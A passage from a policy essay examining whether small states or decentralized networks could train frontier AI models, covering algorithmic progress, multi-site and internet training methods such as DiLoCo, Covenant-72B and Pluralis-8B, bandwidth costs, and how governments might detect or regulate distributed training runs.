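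The cause of the change is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. Its models' loss had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, on larger clusters. If so, the pace should slow again. It is too early to tell, because there is less than a year of data since the change.

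A haven could copy better methods, but it would have to buy chips to match larger clusters. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of Anthropic's recent gains. If the same is true of OpenAI, an estimate of sixfold yearly gains may be too low for 2026.

Loss also doesn't measure the gains from post-training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) says that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining sped up nearly two years after that. Other developers copied the reasoning methods within months.

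### What could slow the spread?

**Secrecy.** Leading developers try hard to protect their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic let outside researchers do the study, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledges that even OpenAI's loss figures help competitors see where the company stands.

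Secrecy probably delays a strong follower by months rather than years. Moonshot had to find or copy the methods it needed, then train and publish its model, yet it was only about three months behind on the general index. But Moonshot has experienced researchers and the chips to test their ideas. The Swiss result suggests that a new team in a small state would learn more slowly.

**Experiments.** The $3–6 million estimate for a training run in two years' time excludes the work needed to prepare for it. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% and 12% of spending on R&D compute. At those proportions, the whole programme would cost about $13–47 million plus salaries, which almost any state could afford. The equivalent figure today is $0.5–1.7 billion. The estimate assumes that experiments get cheaper along with the final run, which is plausible for a developer that mostly copies known methods.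 A developer that had to rediscover secret methods would have many more failed attempts, some at large scale.

**Defences.** Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that governments should use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. The leaders' models can find software flaws months before an open-weight model or a haven's own model can exploit them. That helps only if companies write the fixes and hospitals, banks and power stations install them in time. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, may take years to set up. If an open-weight model gained the dangerous ability within ten months, most of these defences would come too late.

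## Could training be spread across many sites and countries?

A state that can't power or equip a whole training run could split one with other states. Large companies already train single models across several data centres, and the fibre to connect the sites costs little compared with the buildings. Groups of strangers have also trained models together over the ordinary internet, but their largest known run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Spreading a run across sites makes it easier to power and can make it harder to detect, but the run needs at least as many chips as it would at a single site.

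Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that people often confuse two arrangements. In the first, one company links several large data centres and controls the whole training run. In the second, many owners lend machines over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge. The methods are similar, but a government that wanted to stop the first kind of run would know which company to contact.

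### Why the machines have to keep in touch

The simplest way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each batch of text, every site calculates a small correction to each of the model's weights. The sites then average their corrections and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical.

A full set of corrections is as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. If each machine sends and receives a 32-bit number for every parameter, one update takes

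2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or a little over eight days. The whole run would take about 5,000 years.

### How to send less

Exchanging corrections less often saves the most time. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares the total change in its weights. That would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. The resulting model is slightly worse, and the gap grows with the number of sites. Training across eight sites is like training with 1.5 times less compute. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much compute to match a single data centre.

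Sites can also compress what they send. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 would bring the ten years down to about sixteen months. Sites can go further by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest to add to the next round. Some systems also send one part of the model while the chips are still working on another.

Compression doesn't help if the model is too big for one machine's memory, but each machine can hold a few of the model's layers, do its part of the calculation and pass the intermediate results to the next. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how the startup Pluralis Research did this with a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Each passage of 4,096 tokens would have produced about 670 megabits of results at every handover, which take over three seconds to send on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designed the model to shrink these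 results a hundredfold.

Larger models suit this approach better. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend less of their time waiting.

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the training differently. It uses a model made up partly of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. Each machine trains some of the experts and leaves the others unchanged until the next exchange. On 16 separate GPUs, this cut the memory needed per GPU from 55 to 35 gigabytes and the traffic by a third. That model had only 2 billion parameters, and the largest in the paper had 9 billion.

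**Reinforcement learning** is easier to spread out, because most of the work is writing and scoring attempts at tasks. Some machines can write attempts using a copy of the model that is a few updates old, while others train the newest version on the results. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text, but the new weights are much larger. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which would take about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits a second.

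The startup Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to post-train a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, with help from more than 800 machines. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may have been the training recipe rather than the distance between machines. Cursor's post-training across the United States and Europe is better evidence that the method works, but it used data centres rather than volunteers' machines.

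### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

A company with its own fibre doesn't need most of these techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* designs a 10 GW training run for the eastern United States, where no single site could easily supply so much power. The design places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants, each with 300–800 MW to spare, and connects the data centres in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre.

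With 2025 hardware, the network could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as it took to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's example is pretraining a model with 72 trillion parameters. The chips would need about 4.8 seconds to process each batch of text, so Epoch AI allows the sites a quarter of a second to exchange corrections.

Distance hardly matters at this scale, because a signal covers 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is harder to handle. Neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second in each direction. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million, together less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion the data centres would cost without chips. Even if all the chips stopped during every data exchange, the training run would take at most five extra days.

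This design is hypothetical, and Epoch AI doubts that these power plants would provide so much capacity. But companies have tested the main idea. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed over $10 billion of fibre deals to connect its data centres. That is more than twenty times Epoch AI's estimate, though Microsoft's contracts presumably cover much more than one training network.

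Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need several gigawatts. Any link between sites can fail, and each site needs its own permits, builders and materials. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can carry. Multi-site training matters for a haven because the size of the largest single campus no longer limits the size of a run.

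### When the links cross borders

All 23 sites in Epoch AI's design are in one country, where a company can lay fibre beside the highways. A network that included Iceland or Paraguay would depend on cables that other companies own and many customers share. MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits a second, a thirtieth of what each link in the design needs. Sending the corrections for the 72-trillion-parameter model through MAREA would take almost six seconds, longer than the chips take to process a batch.

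A model of today's size would need far less bandwidth. Suppose several countries trained a model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.78 trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek used for V3, each step would take about 18 seconds. If the sites exchanged 16-bit corrections every hundred steps over a connection of one terabit a second, they would spend only 2–3% of the time waiting for data. A rich developer could probably rent such a connection, which would use one two-hundredth of MAREA's capacity.

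The legal and political problems are harder. If each site has a full copy of the model, any host government could seize it. An American developer would also be sending its model abroad every time the sites synchronised. The US government could try to stop this with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

Spreading training across countries protects the developer against losing one host. If Norway closed its site, sites elsewhere with their own copies of the model could continue training with fewer chips. Splitting the model's layers between countries gives less protection, because the run stops if no remaining site has the missing layers.

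### What people have trained over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet so far. The startup Covenant AI let anyone with a suitable server join. Each participant trained its copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. The chips were therefore calculating almost 95% of the time. Each update was 146 times smaller than a full one because it contained only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits.

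Strangers might send useless or harmful updates, so a program tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model and chose which to include. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. At least 70 took part during the run, with an average of 17 contributing at any one time.

These weren't hobbyists' computers. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, the kind of server that companies put in data centres.

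Pluralis tested home hardware instead, training Pluralis-8B on 330 outside machines from May 14 to June 23, 2026. Most of the machines used consumer graphics cards for gaming or professional work. About 60 could take part at once, and machines left more than 600 times. For the same computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of H100s would have. The model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained centrally for comparison.

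The table compares both models with Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which was trained earlier over the internet, and with a model that Meta trained in the ordinary way. Operation counts for all models except INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
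| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 servers, at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines, plus Pluralis's own |
| LLaMA 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | A central cluster |

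Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam, slightly above LLaMA 2 70B at 65.6% and far above INTELLECT-1 at 32.7%. An unfinished 40-billion-parameter model from another internet project, Consilience, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. LLaMA 2 beat Covenant-72B on several other tests, which Lidin and colleagues suspect is due more to differences in training data than to the slow connections.

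The result is more impressive as engineering than as a sign of how capable such models are. Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA 2 with 57% as much compute, but it came 32 months later. If better methods had cut the compute needed sixfold each year, matching LLaMA 2 by then should have taken less than 1% of its compute. Teams training models over the internet have solved much of the communication problem, but they haven't learned most of what the leading developers know about training.

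### Is internet training catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thought their growth would probably slow before then and did not expect them to catch up this decade.

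The 2026 runs fit this forecast but fall short of the earlier trend. Covenant-72B took eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, about fifteen months later. At 20-fold growth a year, it would have taken about forty times as many. Pluralis-8B was only half the size of INTELLECT-1, though Pluralis wanted to test weak hardware rather than set a record. Grok 4 still used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

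Covenant's network may also be slower than the 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second that Epoch AI estimated. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ with all 20 participants working. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about forty years.

But a haven wouldn't have to match the largest run in the world. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would use about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If somebody supplied the machines, a project training over the internet could reach that size in early 2028 at 20-fold growth a year, or around the middle of 2029 at the slower pace between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

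Epoch AI uses two older networks to judge how many machines people might supply. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate it would perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fifth of what the run needs. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. A gigawatt data centre costs roughly the same and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

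Newer graphics cards would let a volunteer network do more. About 100 machines kept Pluralis-8B training for 40 days. At the same efficiency, around 130,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is fewer than the 280,000 GPUs Folding@home had at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, but more than a thousand times as many as Pluralis has shown it can coordinate, and efficiency would probably fall at that scale.

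Bitcoin grew so large because it pays the people who run it. An AI network can't easily do that if every participant can copy the finished model and use it for free. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution for networks in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. The network keeps changing the weights on both sides of each boundary between participants in ways that cancel out. The whole model works as before, but parts copied at different times no longer fit together.

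Repairing such a mismatched copy took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch. Long and colleagues tested this only on models of about a billion parameters or less. If the method works on large models, a network could sell access to its model and pay its contributors. No host government could then seize the whole model from one participant, and no inspector could get a copy to test.

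### What a group of small hosts could gain

Several small states could together power work that none of them could host alone. If eight states shared OpenAI's late-2025 load of 1.9 GW, each would need about 240 MW, roughly a tenth of Iceland's electricity. Experiments are separate jobs, so they can run at different sites without fast links between them.

A network could also use power that is available for only part of the year. Methods such as Covenant's let participants join or leave during a training run, so Bhutan could join in June, when its rivers are high, and leave in the autumn.

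Splitting a single run across sites would also make it harder to spot. If a developer used DiLoCo to split the 10²⁶ run between eight sites, and the quality loss were the same as in published tests on much smaller models, it would need 1.5 times as many chips, or about 43,500 H100s in total. Each site would draw about 7 MW before cooling, small enough that satellites might miss it. A gigawatt campus wouldn't gain this advantage, since splitting it into ten sites would still leave 100 MW at each.

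The developer would need to buy or rent 14,500 extra chips to be less visible. Any state that could block chip sales to one host could block them to all eight, and sales records would show the orders even if satellites missed the buildings. Using several hosts would also involve more people who might reveal the project and more governments that might change their minds. Staff, research methods and customers would be as hard to find as before.

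Pooling therefore helps most with electricity, which several small states already have in reasonable amounts. It helps least when the group can't get chips. Under today's rules, Norway, Iceland, Bhutan and Paraguay can all import chips without an American licence, so they could form a group, though there is no sign that they want to.

### Who could stop a run with no centre?

Kryś and colleagues worry that nobody could shut down a fully decentralized run, because the remaining machines could reorganise and continue whenever some dropped out. Neither of the 2026 runs was fully decentralized. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage from one American company, Cloudflare, and relied on the checking program to choose which updates to use.

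Pluralis ran a gatekeeper that admitted each machine and could refuse to renew its credentials. Pluralis also kept every copy of the model's first and last layers on its own computers. A court order to Cloudflare or Pluralis would at least have interrupted either run. Developers of these networks want to remove such weak points, so governments can't count on the weak points for long.

The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were more reassuring, arguing in Transformer's report that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, even across several sites, so governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of capacity and could share that information. Linking the sites would also require fibre construction that is easy to see.

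The argument about chip purchases still holds. The argument about fibre applies to a network like Epoch AI's 10 GW design, but not to runs like Covenant-72B, which used ordinary internet connections. The list of companies to watch may also be too short now that many frontier models take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer could split a rental of 29,000 H100s among several smaller cloud companies.

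Kryś and colleagues use the term **compute structuring** for dividing a training run between providers so that no part looks big enough to attract attention. They suggest that cloud companies check their customers' identities and compare records, and that chips might report how they are being used. Investigators could also look for data centres that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but INTELLECT-1's sites trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. Records of who is paying for the chips are harder to disguise than this traffic.

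They also suggest that export controls could cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory. Such controls might restrict some machines that are useful for training despite having modest processors, but would not affect chips that people already own.

If models trained over the internet stay far behind the frontier, Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene. These projects could have benefits, such as training on medical or other private data that never leaves its owner's computer. They could also give people an alternative to a few very large companies.

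The American rule of November 2026 addresses compute structuring by applying its threshold of about 760 H100s to the combined total in "linked data centers". As Morrison Foerster explains, the links can be digital, so a Chinese company that rented 500 H100s in each of ten data centres and ran them as one system would be over the limit.

The clause clearly fits a company that runs one job across its own sites, but it fits a network of strangers less well. At the minimum of eight chips each, Covenant's 20 servers come to about half the threshold, so the rule would not have applied even if they had been counted together. The rule also depends on what an exporter knows. In a larger network, each owner might know only about its own machines, and it may be hard to prove that someone with eight chips knew what the other thousand participants were doing.

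A government worried about havens could borrow the idea for a safety law and count all the linked computing power used to train a model, whoever the customer is. The EU's AI Act already counts a model's total training compute rather than the amount at each site. Regulators would still need someone to tell them that the sites were working together, and a cloud company in a haven would have no duty to tell them.
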